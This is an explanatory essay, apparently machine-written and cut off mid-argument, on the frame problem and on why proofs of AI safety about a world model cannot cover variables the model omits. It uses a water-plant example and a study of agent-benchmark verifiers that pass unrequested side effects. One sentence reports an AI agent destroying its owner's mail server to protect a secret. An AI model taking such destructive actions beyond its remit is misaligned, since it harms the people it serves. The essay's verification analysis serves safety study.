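# The frame problem and certifying what an AI plan leaves unchanged

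## The frame problem, and what a safety certificate consists of

The frame problem is the problem of stating what actions leave unchanged without listing every unchanged thing. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) encountered it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, while working out how a computer program could prove, before acting, that a course of action would reach its goal. Besides facts about what each step changes, such a proof needs many facts about what the step leaves unchanged, most of them so obvious that nobody would think to write them down.

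The frame problem also arises in AI safety. Some researchers want the developers of powerful AI systems to supply a mathematical proof of safety. Any such proof is about a model of the world, and a model leaves some things out. So it matters how much the proof can establish about what an AI's plan leaves unchanged.

### Situations, fluents and actions

McCarthy and Hayes, both computer scientists, described a program that represents its beliefs as sentences of formal logic and acts on a strategy once it has proved that the strategy will work. They also described a simpler version, the "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". This version checks a proof that a person gives it and carries out the strategy if the steps are correct. It does not look for strategies or proofs itself.

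Their formalism, which became known as the situation calculus, has three main ingredients. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can write down a complete state, so the program only has some facts about it. A *fluent* is a property that can change over time. Formally, it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, often true or false. For example, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. *Actions* lead from one situation to another, and result(p, σ, s) is the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s.

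An effect is then a formula about two situations. For example, if a person in situation s is standing at a safe and has a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation that results from using the key. To prove that a whole plan works, one starts from the facts about the first situation, applies the formula for each action in order, and checks whether the goal is true at the end.

### Why the obvious does not follow

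The 1969 paper illustrates the problem with a telephone call. One person looks up another's number in the phone book and dials it, and the program should conclude that the two are now in conversation. McCarthy and Hayes wrote down seven premises that seem sufficient, including that the caller has a telephone and a phone book, that the other person is at home and has a listed number, and that looking up a listed number gives the caller the right number.

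The conclusion does not follow. Dialling works if the caller has a telephone and the other person is at home at the moment of dialling, but the premises establish these conditions only for the situation before the lookup. They do not rule out that looking up the number causes the caller to lose the telephone or the other person to leave home. McCarthy and Hayes fixed this by adding to the lookup formula that these particular conditions stay unchanged, and they called the additions "quite ad hoc".

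A cleaner illustration, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, has only two actions, painting and moving, with one effect formula for each:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The two formulas imply that A ends up in the garden, but not that it stays blue, even though anyone would expect it to. The painting formula gives A's colour only in the situation between the painting and the move. No formula links A's colour in that situation to its colour in the next one, after the move.

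The formulas allow A to arrive blue, red or green. A conclusion follows in logic only if it is true in every case the premises allow, so the formulas don't imply that A's colour changes or that it stays the same.

Showing that something is still absent requires the same support as showing that it is still present. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz gives an example in which Alice is in a room, Carol is outside it, and Bob walks in. The formula that anyone who enters is then in the room implies that Bob is in the room, but not that Alice is still there or that Carol is still outside.

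### Frame axioms, and how many there are

The direct remedy is to write the missing facts down. A formula saying that a given action leaves a given fluent as it was is a *frame axiom*. Painting and moving need two of them:

- After Move(x, p), object x has whatever colour it had before.
- After Paint(x, c), object x is wherever it was before.

With these in place, the blue object reaches the garden. The drawback is that many such formulas are needed, because each pair of an action and a fluent it does not affect needs its own frame axiom. M actions and N fluents make M times N pairs, which is the number of conditions McCarthy and Hayes said one might have to write. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the number as "almost" M times N, because in a few of the pairs the action does affect the fluent, and those get an effect formula instead.

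Most actions affect very few fluents, so the number of frame axioms is close to the number of actions times the number of fluents. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, if each action changes three fluents, there are 300 effects and 99,700 frame axioms. Adding one more fluent to the description can require up to 100 new formulas, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves that fluent unchanged.

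### The law of inertia, and two neighbouring problems

People do not keep a list like that. They assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them, which researchers call the *law of inertia*. The law covers processes as well as things at rest. *Commonsense Reasoning, 2nd Edition* (Mueller, 2014) gives the examples of a book that stays on the table unless someone picks it up and a falling object that keeps falling until it hits something. McCarthy and Hayes had already sketched a version of the idea. A programmer would attach a set of fluents to a "frame" (presumably the source of the problem's name) and describe each action by the fluents it changes. The program would then presume that the rest had not changed.

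Classical logic has no good way to express the law of inertia, because the law has exceptions that nobody can list ahead of time. For example, moving an object does not change its colour, unless someone moves it into a pot of paint. A program that learns about the pot has to withdraw its earlier conclusion that the colour stays the same, but in classical logic a new premise can add conclusions and never remove one.

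So the law has to be a *default*, a rule that yields a conclusion only as long as nothing else contradicts it. The logician Raymond Reiter proposed one in 1980. In Lifschitz's account it amounts to the following: if x has a property before an action, and one can assume without contradiction that x still has it afterwards, then conclude that x still has it. Making such rules give the right answers took years of work, and logicians now regard the technical problem as largely solved. (Philosophers borrowed the name for a wider question, how a thinker can tell which facts are relevant to an action in the first place, and that one is still in dispute.)

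A related difficulty, the *ramification problem*, is accounting for an action's indirect effects. For example, when a robot takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard, a spoon resting in the cup moves too, although the formula for moving cups contains nothing about spoons.

The *qualification problem* is the problem of unlisted preconditions. McCarthy illustrated it in *Circumscription* with a rowboat. To cross a river in one, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However long the list gets, someone can always think of another requirement. The telephone example has the same problem, because the page with the number may be missing from the book or the phone system may be out of order.

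### The three parts of a certificate

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known proposal for proving AI systems safe. It criticizes current practice for relying on testing, which can find failures but can't show that there are none. For systems that could do serious damage, the paper calls for a quantitative argument that the system is safe, as engineers already provide for aircraft and nuclear plants. This argument would be built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

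The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, a proof can only cover the relation between a system's inputs and outputs, for example that a controller never sends the "open" command to two valves at once. People mostly care about outcomes, such as whether the tank overflows, and a proof about those must include a description of the valves and the tank. Engineers can write the model by hand, as they have done for aircraft controllers, or a machine can learn it from data. Where people or other very complicated systems are involved, the model can allow for a set of possible behaviours. The model need not be complete. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, how much detail it needs depends on the safety specification and on where the system will operate.

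The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, written in the world model's variables. Writing one is routine for narrow jobs, such as requiring that a robot not collide with anything or that a drone stay inside a region. It is much harder for a general-purpose assistant that must never do "harm", because people disagree about what counts as harm in edge cases.

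The *verifier* provides assurance that the AI system, or a particular output, meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest assurance is a formal proof, and weaker versions include an upper bound on the probability of a violation. A *certificate* here means a proof that others can check. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can do it. People relying on the certificate therefore don't have to understand how the AI works or follow the proof, but they do have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model.

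One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires the machine to refuse sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen or toxin. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each order, the system must show that the risk of harmful use is below a fixed bound.

The parts correspond closely to the setting of 1969. The effect formulas and frame axioms make up a small world model, the formula for the goal serves as the specification, and the Missouri program is a verifier. McCarthy and Hayes also cautioned that an action other than the one that will actually occur leads to one definite situation only within some *representation* of the world, not in the world itself. This caution applies to the newer formalism too, and the phrase "relative to the world model" in the definition of a certificate marks a similar limit.

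### A water plant with three fluents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* defines a planning problem as an initial situation, a set of actions with their preconditions and effects, and a goal. A solution is defined there as a sequence of actions that leads from the initial situation to the goal. As a small example, suppose that an AI system has to plan the maintenance of a town's water plant. Its model has three fluents, TankFull, PipesDisinfected and FilterClean, and three actions, which for brevity are always possible.

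| Action | TankFull | PipesDisinfected | FilterClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| fill | becomes true | no effect | no effect |
| disinfect | no effect | becomes true | no effect |
| flush | becomes false | no effect | becomes true |

Flushing uses up the water in the tank, which is why it has two effects. Of the nine pairs of action and fluent, four are effects and five are not, so the model needs five frame axioms. Leaving out the person who acts, and reading "↔" as "is true exactly when", they are as follows, for every situation s:

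1. PipesDisinfected(result(fill, s)) ↔ PipesDisinfected(s)
2. FilterClean(result(fill, s)) ↔ FilterClean(s)
3. TankFull(result(disinfect, s)) ↔ TankFull(s)
4. FilterClean(result(disinfect, s)) ↔ FilterClean(s)
5. PipesDisinfected(result(flush, s)) ↔ PipesDisinfected(s)

The goal is for all three fluents to be true at the end. This goal can also serve as the safety specification, because a plant with a dirty filter or undisinfected pipes should not supply drinking water.

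Plan A is to flush, then disinfect, then fill. After the flush, the filter is clean. Disinfecting makes PipesDisinfected true, and by axiom 4 the filter is still clean. Filling makes TankFull true, and by axioms 1 and 2 the pipes are still disinfected and the filter is still clean. All three fluents are now true, which completes the proof. The proof works from any initial situation, because each fluent becomes true at some step of the plan. Without the frame axioms, all that follows about the final situation is that the tank is full, just as only the claim about the garden followed in the painting example.

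Plan B is to disinfect, then flush, then fill. Disinfecting makes PipesDisinfected true. Flushing makes FilterClean true and empties the tank, and by axiom 5 the pipes are still disinfected. Filling then completes the goal by axioms 1 and 2, as before. This proof is as valid as the other one. The verifier does reject some orders. For example, a plan that ends with the flush fails because it leaves the tank empty.

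The plans differ in what the flush sends down a drain into a creek. The plant disinfects the pipes by filling them with heavily chlorinated water. Plan A flushes the pipes before any of that chlorine is in the system, while plan B flushes the heavily chlorinated water into the creek. The model has no fluent for the creek, so both plans get their certificate.

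## What a proof about a model leaves unsaid

Plan B got its certificate because the plant's model has no fluent for the creek. A stricter verifier would have passed it too, because a proof about a model can cover only what the model's variables can express. This limit applies to every model, whether it has three fluents or simulates a whole city.

It is normal to check a plan relative to a model. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020), a paper on a logic for planning, describes existing tools as verifying plans "against some domain model". These tools check, for example, whether each action's preconditions hold, whether the plan ends and whether it reaches the goal.

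### Two worlds that agree on the modelled variables

Let V be the set of variables in the model and U the set of omitted variables, meaning everything else in the world that can change. At the water plant, V contains TankFull, PipesDisinfected and FilterClean. U includes the chlorine level in the creek, the weather and the price of eggs. A *world* is a complete history, with a value for every variable in V and U at every moment.

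Now take two worlds, w₁ and w₂, that agree on V throughout and differ somewhere in U.

1. A safety specification is a sentence about the variables in V. Its simplest parts are claims like "FilterClean is true at the end", and words like "and", "not" and "at every moment" join them together.
2. Each of the simplest parts is true in both worlds or false in both, because the worlds agree on V.
3. The truth of a longer sentence depends only on the truth of its parts, so the longer sentences come out the same in both worlds as well.
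4. Therefore w₁ and w₂ satisfy exactly the same sentences over V.
5. A sentence that forbade an effect on U would have to be false in a world with that effect and true in a world that differs only in lacking it. By step 4, no sentence over V can do this.

For example, suppose two towns run plan B. In one town the plant's drain leads to the creek, and in the other it leads to a sealed holding tank. The three fluents go through the same values in both towns, so any specification in terms of V holds in both or in neither, even though fish die only in the town that drains into the creek.

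In the same town, plans A and B both end with all three fluents true, so no specification about the final situation can distinguish them. But they do differ in V along the way, because in plan B the flush comes when PipesDisinfected is already true. Someone who knew about the creek could add the rule "never flush while PipesDisinfected is true", and the verifier would then reject plan B.

This rule is a poor substitute for a rule about the creek. It also rejects plan B in the town with the holding tank, where the plan does no harm. Because nothing in the model makes PipesDisinfected false again, the rule forbids every later flush, including one a year later when the chlorine is gone. Nobody would think of writing the rule without having already thought of the creek.

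The argument also applies to certificates that give an upper bound on the chance of a violation instead of ruling it out. Someone still has to describe the violation in terms of V, so a bound of one in a million on the chance that the tank ends up empty doesn't bound the chance that the fish die.

### The same gap in software that grades AI agents

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) reports a working example. In the AppWorld benchmark, AI agents operate simulated everyday apps, and tests then inspect the apps' data to decide whether the agent did its task. One task is to send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. Abrich repeated the last request in the correct solution, so that one coworker received two.

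The tests passed this run because they match each new request to an expected share by its receiver, which merges the duplicate with the original, and none of them counts the requests. They therefore couldn't distinguish this run from the correct one. When Abrich added a count, the tests rejected the run with the duplicate and still passed the correct run.

In this case the number of requests was in the database, but the tests left it out. So a variable can be in the model and still be unprotected if the specification doesn't mention it. The argument above therefore applies only to the variables the specification mentions, which may be a smaller set than V.

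Abrich also planted missing work and wrong values in AppWorld and in a second benchmark, WorkArena. None of these produced a confirmed wrong pass; every confirmed error was an extra change nobody had requested. These results don't establish a general error rate, because Abrich wrote the edits by hand after reading the tests' source code, and also heads a company that develops tools for checking automated actions. But the duplicates are real, and anyone can see from the tests why they pass.

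Abrich explicitly connects the finding to the 1969 frame problem. A correct run must meet a *postcondition* (the requested changes happened) and a *frame condition* (nothing else changed). The two benchmarks check the postcondition much more reliably than the frame condition.

Other safety researchers had already made the connection from the agent's side. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discuss a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and so will probably knock over a vase in its way. They add in a footnote that avoiding such damage "seems related to the frame problem". Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) state the relation outright in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. More recently, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) drew the comparison for an AI agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect someone's secret, which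 left its owner unable to use the server.

### Inward influence and outward effect

An omitted variable can cause trouble in two ways, depending on the direction of the causation.

*Inward influence* occurs when a variable left out of the model changes one that is in it. Suppose heavy rain washes mud into the plant while plan A is filling the tank, and the mud fouls the filter. Axiom 2, that filling leaves FilterClean unchanged, is then false of the real plant. The proof is still valid, since its conclusion follows from its premises, but the conclusion is false because the filter ends up dirty.

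An *outward effect* occurs when a plan changes a variable that the model omits. If plan B runs in good weather, every axiom is true of the plant, and the tank ends up full, the pipes disinfected and the filter clean, as certified. The plan also contaminates the creek with chlorine. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover the creek because the model omits it.

An inward influence shows up in V. If the model predicted a clean filter and an operator finds a dirty one, the operator can look for the cause. An outward effect need not produce any mismatch. V can have the same values throughout whether or not chlorine enters the creek, so the model's predictions about V can all be right even if the chlorine kills everything living there.

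Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021) make a similar distinction in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a survey of harm from incomplete models. Among other things, they ask whether a side effect stops the system from completing its task. Self-driving cars in Boston came to a halt because the local seagulls stood in the street and would not move. Developers later added the missing knowledge that edging forward startles the birds. This kind of failure is easy to notice because the car stops making progress. But a car that drives fast through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian still reaches its destination. Saisubramanian and colleagues judge that side effects that don't interfere with the task are typically difficult to identify at design time.

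A plan's effect on something outside the model can in turn change something inside it. For example, the chlorine might kill the creek's waterweed, and dead weed might drift into the plant's intake and clog the filter. The certificate would then be wrong about the filter as well, but somebody at the plant would notice the clog.

### When a proof carries over to the world

A proof about V is true of the real world if the model is a *sound abstraction* of the true dynamics. This means that the model allows everything the modelled variables can do in reality, though it may also allow things they can't do. Dalrymple and colleagues define the term in a footnote to the guaranteed safe AI paper.

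To put this in symbols, let T(p) be the set of worlds that could really come about when someone runs plan p. Let T(p)|V be the same worlds with everything outside V struck out, and let M(p) be the set of histories of V that the model allows. The model is sound for p if

T(p)|V ⊆ M(p).

Suppose that a verifier has proved that a specification holds in every history in M(p). Every real history of V is one of those, so the specification holds in reality too. (This works only for claims about every possible history. A proof that a plan *can* reach some state may not carry over, because the model may allow a history that never happens in reality.)

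The plant's model is not sound in this sense. It allows exactly one history for each starting situation and plan, and that history doesn't include mud fouling the filter during filling. A modeller could include such events by letting the filter become dirty at any step, which would make the model nondeterministic. But then neither plan would have a proof, since the filter could always become dirty at the last moment.

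Software engineers have a compact way of writing down this dependence on the world. As *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) explains, Zave and Jackson argued in 1997 that engineers pay too much attention to code and too little to its surroundings. They expressed the relation as

S, K ⊢ R,

where S describes the machine's behaviour, K is knowledge about its surroundings, R is the requirement, and ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left. Sending a control signal belongs to S, and an elevator arriving safely at the desired floor belongs to R. The signal guarantees the arrival only together with facts about things like the motor and the cable, which belong to K. An inward influence that nobody allowed for makes K false. An outward effect can happen even when K is true and the derivation is correct, because the people who wrote R left something out.

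So a sound model protects against outside influences on V, but not against effects on things outside V. The definition compares M(p) with T(p)|V, which already excludes everything outside V. Even if a model matched the behaviour of the real tank, pipes and filter perfectly, floods included, the creek would not appear on either side of the comparison.

Treating unstated facts as unknown doesn't help if the model's language can't express them. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), a paper on checking robots' plans, contrasts two conventions. Under the *closed-world assumption*, any statement that the verifier does not know to be true counts as false, so a verifier with no information about a stove will treat "the stove works" as false and reject a plan to cook on it. Under the *open-world assumption*, the statement counts as unknown. The paper argues for the open-world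 assumption in safety-critical checking, and it is the more accurate way to treat gaps in what a robot can see. But neither convention covers a statement like "the creek is free of chlorine", which can't be made in the plant's language and so can't be classed as false or unknown there.

### Can a finite list state what stays the same?

It is tempting to sum all this up by claiming that no finite list could ever state everything that a plan leaves unchanged. For a fixed vocabulary, this claim is false. One formula is enough:

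For every action a, fluent f and situation s: if f is not among the listed effects of a, then f(result(a, s)) = f(s).

This formula replaces the plant's five frame axioms. The modeller only has to list the four effects and state that the three names stand for three different fluents. Without that statement, FilterClean could be another name for TankFull, and filling would then affect it. In the larger example with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, the formula replaces 99,700 frame axioms.

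Planning programs have long assumed that anything an action's effect list does not mention stays as it was. *Actions You Can Handle* (2021), a paper about verifying AI plans, describes this assumption in the planning system STRIPS. It also traces the "frame rule" that programmers use in proofs about software back to the frame problem in AI.

But "every fluent" in the formula means every fluent in the model. The formula determines what happens to the tank, the pipes and the filter, and it implies nothing about the creek, which isn't in the model.

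Adding the creek to the model can even make things worse. Suppose the modeller adds a fluent CreekClean but forgets to list it among the effects of flushing. With individual frame axioms, nothing would follow about the creek after a flush unless someone had written an axiom for flushing and CreekClean, so a verifier could not prove the creek clean. With the single formula, the verifier can give a valid proof that plan B leaves a clean creek clean, even though this is false.

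If the formula instead ranged over every physical quantity, no action could satisfy it. Opening a valve moves air, warms a motor and uses electricity, and nobody could list all the consequences. As a safety specification, the formula would reject plan A as well as plan B. A commenter raises this difficulty under *A list of core AI safety problems*, a post by David Dalrymple, first author on the guaranteed safe AI paper. The commenter points out that an AI has to do many things that have butterfly effects on the future to accomplish its goals, so its rules have to permit those effects and still forbid others, such as feeding people propaganda.

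How much an action changes also depends on what counts as a property. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this with an invented property, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Every particle in the universe is a "fridgeon" while Fodor's fridge is running, and none is while it is off. Turning off the fridge therefore changes a property of every particle in the universe. Logic allows such a property, and one short formula can describe the change. But the law of inertia is plausible only for a sensible choice of objects and properties, and a logician can't derive that choice from the law itself.

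Even a check on a database needs exceptions, although the database's whole state is finite and a program can read all of it. Abrich's audit ignores ids and timestamps because they can differ between two equally correct runs. Abrich suggests replacing separate tests for each task with a single comparison between the complete end state and the expected one. This comparison would have to allow for fields that legitimately vary and for tasks with several acceptable outcomes.

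Someone also has to judge which extra changes are bad. In one agent run that Abrich looked at, the agent added the right songs to a queue but also started playing music. Abrich counts this as an unrequested change, but neither the original nor the repaired tests flagged it. Some users would be annoyed, while others would not care.

So the useful requirement is that nothing else *that matters* changes. Researchers use the same qualification for AI systems meant to have little effect on the world. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) suggest that if people can describe the universe with a huge number of "disparate but well-chosen variables", an action has low impact if it barely changes the values of those variables. The quality of this definition depends almost entirely on which variables are chosen.

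### Brevity, completeness and what matters

There are three separate questions here, and an answer to one of them does not answer the others:

- **Brevity:** Can one state the non-effects without writing out each of them?
- **Completeness:** Are the listed causes of change in the modelled variables all the causes there are?
- **What matters:** Do the variables in the specification cover everything that people want to protect?

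The technical problem of 1969 is about brevity, and the single formula above answers it.

Whether a model is complete depends on facts about the world, so logic alone cannot establish that flushing is the only thing that ever changes a filter's state. The usual formulas for this purpose, called successor state axioms, state all the conditions under which a fluent changes. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012) concludes that they "fully capture a toy domain at best", because it is essentially impossible to assert all the ways something could change in a real situation. The paper suggests that such formulas may still be true with probability 1 − ε, for some small ε above zero.

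That may be good enough for everyday planning, but the errors can accumulate. If the formulas fail in one step in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in a 100-step plan can be as high as 10 percent.

What matters depends partly on values. A model of the plant could list every possible cause of a dirty filter and still leave out the creek. A model that includes the variable CreekClean but omits the effect of flushing on it has the right variable but an incomplete list of causes.

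Definition 3.1 in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues sets out what counts as guaranteed safe AI. Its third clause requires modelling all effects relevant to the safety specification. The plant's specification mentions only the tank, the pipes and the filter, so a model can leave out the chlorine in the creek and still meet the clause, as long as that chlorine has no influence on those three.

The clause protects the creek only if someone has put the creek in the specification, so it assumes that someone has already decided what matters. It also assumes that the modeller has found *all* the ways the plan and its surroundings can affect the things the specification mentions.

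The definition describes what a guaranteed safe system would need and doesn't claim that anyone has built one, so this isn't an error in it. But people have to check whether a project meets the clause, because the verifier works only from the model and the specification, and the clause is about how those two relate to the world.

Dalrymple accepts this in his post. He hopes that a team of people can check the model's *ontology* (its choice of objects and properties) and the specification, both of which should be far simpler than the plans. He would also have people look at simulated consequences to spot safety properties they forgot to specify. This could help them notice an effect that is in the model but missing from the specification, like the number of payment requests in AppWorld. They would still miss an effect that isn't in the model, because a simulation of plan B would show the tank,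 the pipes and the filter, but not the creek.

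## Assuming that only the listed causes act

The oldest answer to the frame problem is to list what each action changes and assume that everything else stays as it was. Programmers built this assumption into planning software almost at once, but it took logicians until 1991 to express it in short formulas that give the right conclusions and can serve as premises in an ordinary proof. This matters for a safety certificate because people can read and dispute a premise but easily overlook an assumption inside a program's code.

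### STRIPS

STRIPS was a planning program for a robot that moved around and pushed boxes. Nilsson and Fikes described it in *STRIPS* (1970), a year before their better-known conference paper (Fikes and Nilsson 1971). They were reacting to a planner by Cordell Green, which did everything by logical proof and therefore needed frame axioms, such as one stating that objects stay in place when the robot moves. After every move in a plan, Green's program might have to prove again that some box had not moved.

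In STRIPS, each action has a precondition, an *add list* of facts that become true and a *delete list* of facts that may no longer be true. To update its list of facts after an action, the program removes those on the delete list and puts in those on the add list. For example, flushing the water plant would have FilterClean on its add list and TankFull on its delete list. PipesDisinfected is on neither, so it stays in the list of facts and the program does no work on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Drew McDermott later called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, after the saying "let sleeping dogs lie."

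Facts derived from other facts needed special care. For example, the program may have inferred from two boxes' positions that they are next to each other and recorded this. When the robot pushes one box away, this record must also be deleted, although "next to" is not on the delete list for pushing. Nilsson and Fikes handled this by choosing a set of basic facts, such as positions, and storing each derived fact with the basic facts it depended on.

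STRIPS updates its world model outside logic. It uses a theorem prover to check whether an action's precondition or the goal is true at a given moment, but it has no formula stating that unlisted facts persist, and logicians wanted one.

### Minimising abnormal change

McCarthy's proposal used *circumscription*, a method for making a chosen predicate, here "abnormal", true of as few things as possible. One general axiom replaces all the frame axioms: a fact that is true before an event is true afterwards unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. Circumscription then keeps only the *minimal models*. A model is a complete way for things to go that satisfies all the axioms, and it is minimal if no other model lacks some of its abnormalities without adding new ones. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model.

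This handles the pot of paint, because once someone adds that moving an object into it is abnormal with respect to colour, the program no longer infers that the object keeps its colour.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried the method on a very small story, which became known as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. There are four axioms:

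1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, then shooting makes the person dead, and "alive" is abnormal with respect to that shooting.
4. If a fact is true and not abnormal with respect to an event, it is still true after the event.

Waiting has no listed effects, so the gun should still be loaded when it is fired and the person should die, but the axioms have two minimal models.

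| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | "alive" with respect to shooting |
| Unwanted model | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | "loaded" with respect to waiting |

In the unwanted model, the gun unloads itself during the wait. This breaks none of the axioms. Axiom 3 applies only to a loaded gun, so the shot has no effect and "alive" can be normal throughout. The unloading counts as one abnormality during the wait, which axiom 4 allows.

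Every model contains at least one abnormality. If the person is alive and the gun is loaded at the moment of the shot, axiom 3 produces one. If either fact has stopped being true by then, axiom 4 does. Each of the two models has exactly one abnormality, and the two abnormalities are different, so neither model counts as smaller. It follows only that the person is dead or alive at the end of the story.

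One can find the intended model by starting at the beginning and assuming at each step that things are normal. Starting at the end leads to the unwanted model. If one first assumes that the person survives the shot, as normal, then the gun can't have been loaded, so something must have happened to it during the wait. Hanks and McDermott showed that Reiter's default logic and McDermott's own logic have the same problem, and they gave a longer version of the argument in *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987).

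An obvious repair is to prefer models in which abnormal changes happen as late as possible. Yoav Shoham built a logic on this preference, and Vladimir Lifschitz devised a form of circumscription that can express it. Both handle the shooting correctly. Hanks and McDermott objected that the result now depended entirely on the preference, which needed a justification that the logic did not supply. The preference also fails in other cases. If someone parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening, preferring late changes implies that it disappeared just before the owner came back, for which there is no evidence.

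Minimising change can also lead to conclusions that are too strong. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, gives the example of a robot that drops an object without knowing whether it is fragile. The axioms state only that a fragile object breaks when dropped. Nothing breaks in the model with the fewest changes, so minimising change implies that the object is intact and therefore not fragile.

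This failure is worse for a certificate than the one in the shooting problem, where a verifier that can't determine whether the person is dead produces no proof. If a verifier infers that a dropped glass is intact because breaking would be a change, it certifies a claim it has no grounds for.

### From "if" to "if and only if"

In 1987 Andrew Haas proposed the solution that lasted, which starts from the changes instead of the actions and does not minimise anything. It lists the actions that can produce each kind of change. Schubert developed the idea and named the resulting formulas *explanation closure* axioms, because each one gives a complete set of explanations for a change. For example, if a robot stops holding an object, then it either put the object down or dropped it. A robot that has only walked across the room did neither, so it is still holding the object.

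A list like this is short because few actions change any given fluent. Schubert describes the step from effects to closure as roughly "changing all the 'if's to 'if and only if's". With this change, an object changes colour if and only if someone paints or dyes it.

The dropped object is no longer a problem. The modeller writes that fragile objects break when dropped and, separately, that an object breaks only if the robot drops it. These statements do not determine whether the dropped object is broken, which is correct. If somebody later finds it broken, it follows that the robot dropped it.

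Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, combined these ideas with work by Edwin Pednault into a recipe that produces the formulas mechanically. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (2018), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, set it out as follows. For each fluent F, collect everything that can make it true into one condition, γ⁺(a, s), meaning that doing action a in situation s makes F true. Collect everything that can make it false into another condition, γ⁻(a, s). Then write a *successor state axiom*:

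F(result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)).

A condition F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. The full version adds that the action must be possible and that no action may make F both true and false. For example, an object is broken after an action if and only if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, the action was exploding a bomb next to it, or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it.

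The water plant has four effects to sort. Only filling makes TankFull true, so γ⁺ is a = fill, and only flushing makes it false, so γ⁻ is a = flush. Disinfecting makes PipesDisinfected true, flushing makes FilterClean true, and no action makes either of them false. For those two, γ⁻ is never satisfied and drops out. The result is three axioms:

- TankFull(result(a, s)) ↔ a = fill ∨ (TankFull(s) ∧ a ≠ flush)
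- PipesDisinfected(result(a, s)) ↔ a = disinfect ∨ PipesDisinfected(s)
- FilterClean(result(a, s)) ↔ a = flush ∨ FilterClean(s)

These formulas contain all four effects and all five frame axioms. Substituting "disinfect" for a in the first line gives the frame axiom that disinfecting leaves the tank as it was. Disinfecting is not filling, so the first alternative is false. It is not flushing either, so the line reduces to TankFull(result(disinfect, s)) ↔ TankFull(s). The other four frame axioms follow in the same way. The only extra premise is that the three action names stand for three different actions.

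The saving grows with the size of the model. The earlier example with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents needs only 1,000 successor state axioms, and each effect appears in them once.

The recipe also disposes of the Yale shooting problem. Loading is the only listed way for the gun to become loaded, and the story has no listed way for it to become unloaded:

- Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ Loaded(s)
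- Alive(result(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

The gun is therefore still loaded after the wait, and the person dies. The model in which the gun unloads itself violates the first formula. This derivation uses only classical logic, without any rule about early or late changes.

Ordinary logic makes it harder to add a newly discovered cause. Suppose the plant's modeller learns that storms foul the filter and adds a storm event with that effect. The axiom for FilterClean already implies that only a flush can change the filter, which contradicts the new effect. The modeller has to rewrite the axiom and prove every plan again. With a default, adding the new fact would have been enough. For certificates, the extra work is arguably welcome, because people should recheck old proofs when they discover a cause those proofs excluded.

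### Working backwards from the goal

Successor state axioms allow a simple proof method called *regression*. The left side of each axiom is a statement about the situation after an action, and the right side is a statement about the situation before it. Replacing left sides with right sides, one action at a time, turns a question about the end of a plan into a question about its start.

Plan B is to disinfect, flush and then fill. It starts in situation s₀, and the three actions lead to s₁, s₂ and s₃ in turn. The goal is that all three fluents are true in s₃.

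1. TankFull(s₃): the last action was filling, so this is true.
2. FilterClean(s₃): filling is not flushing, so this reduces to FilterClean(s₂). The action before s₂ was flushing, so it is true.
3. PipesDisinfected(s₃): filling is not disinfecting, so this reduces to PipesDisinfected(s₂). Flushing is not disinfecting either, so it reduces further to PipesDisinfected(s₁). The action before s₁ was disinfecting, so it is true.

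Nothing about s₀ is left over, which means that the plan reaches its goal from any starting situation.

Regression often leaves a condition on the initial state, and the plan works exactly when that condition holds. If the operators disinfect and fill without flushing, regression reduces the goal to FilterClean(s₀), so this shorter plan works if and only if the filter was clean at the start. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, where regression reduces the claim that a light switch is up after two toggles to the claim that it was up at the start.

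The method is at its best once someone has thought of the creek. Suppose the modeller adds CreekClean and lists one cause that makes it false, namely flushing while the pipes are disinfected:

CreekClean(result(a, s)) ↔ CreekClean(s) ∧ ¬(a = flush ∧ PipesDisinfected(s)).

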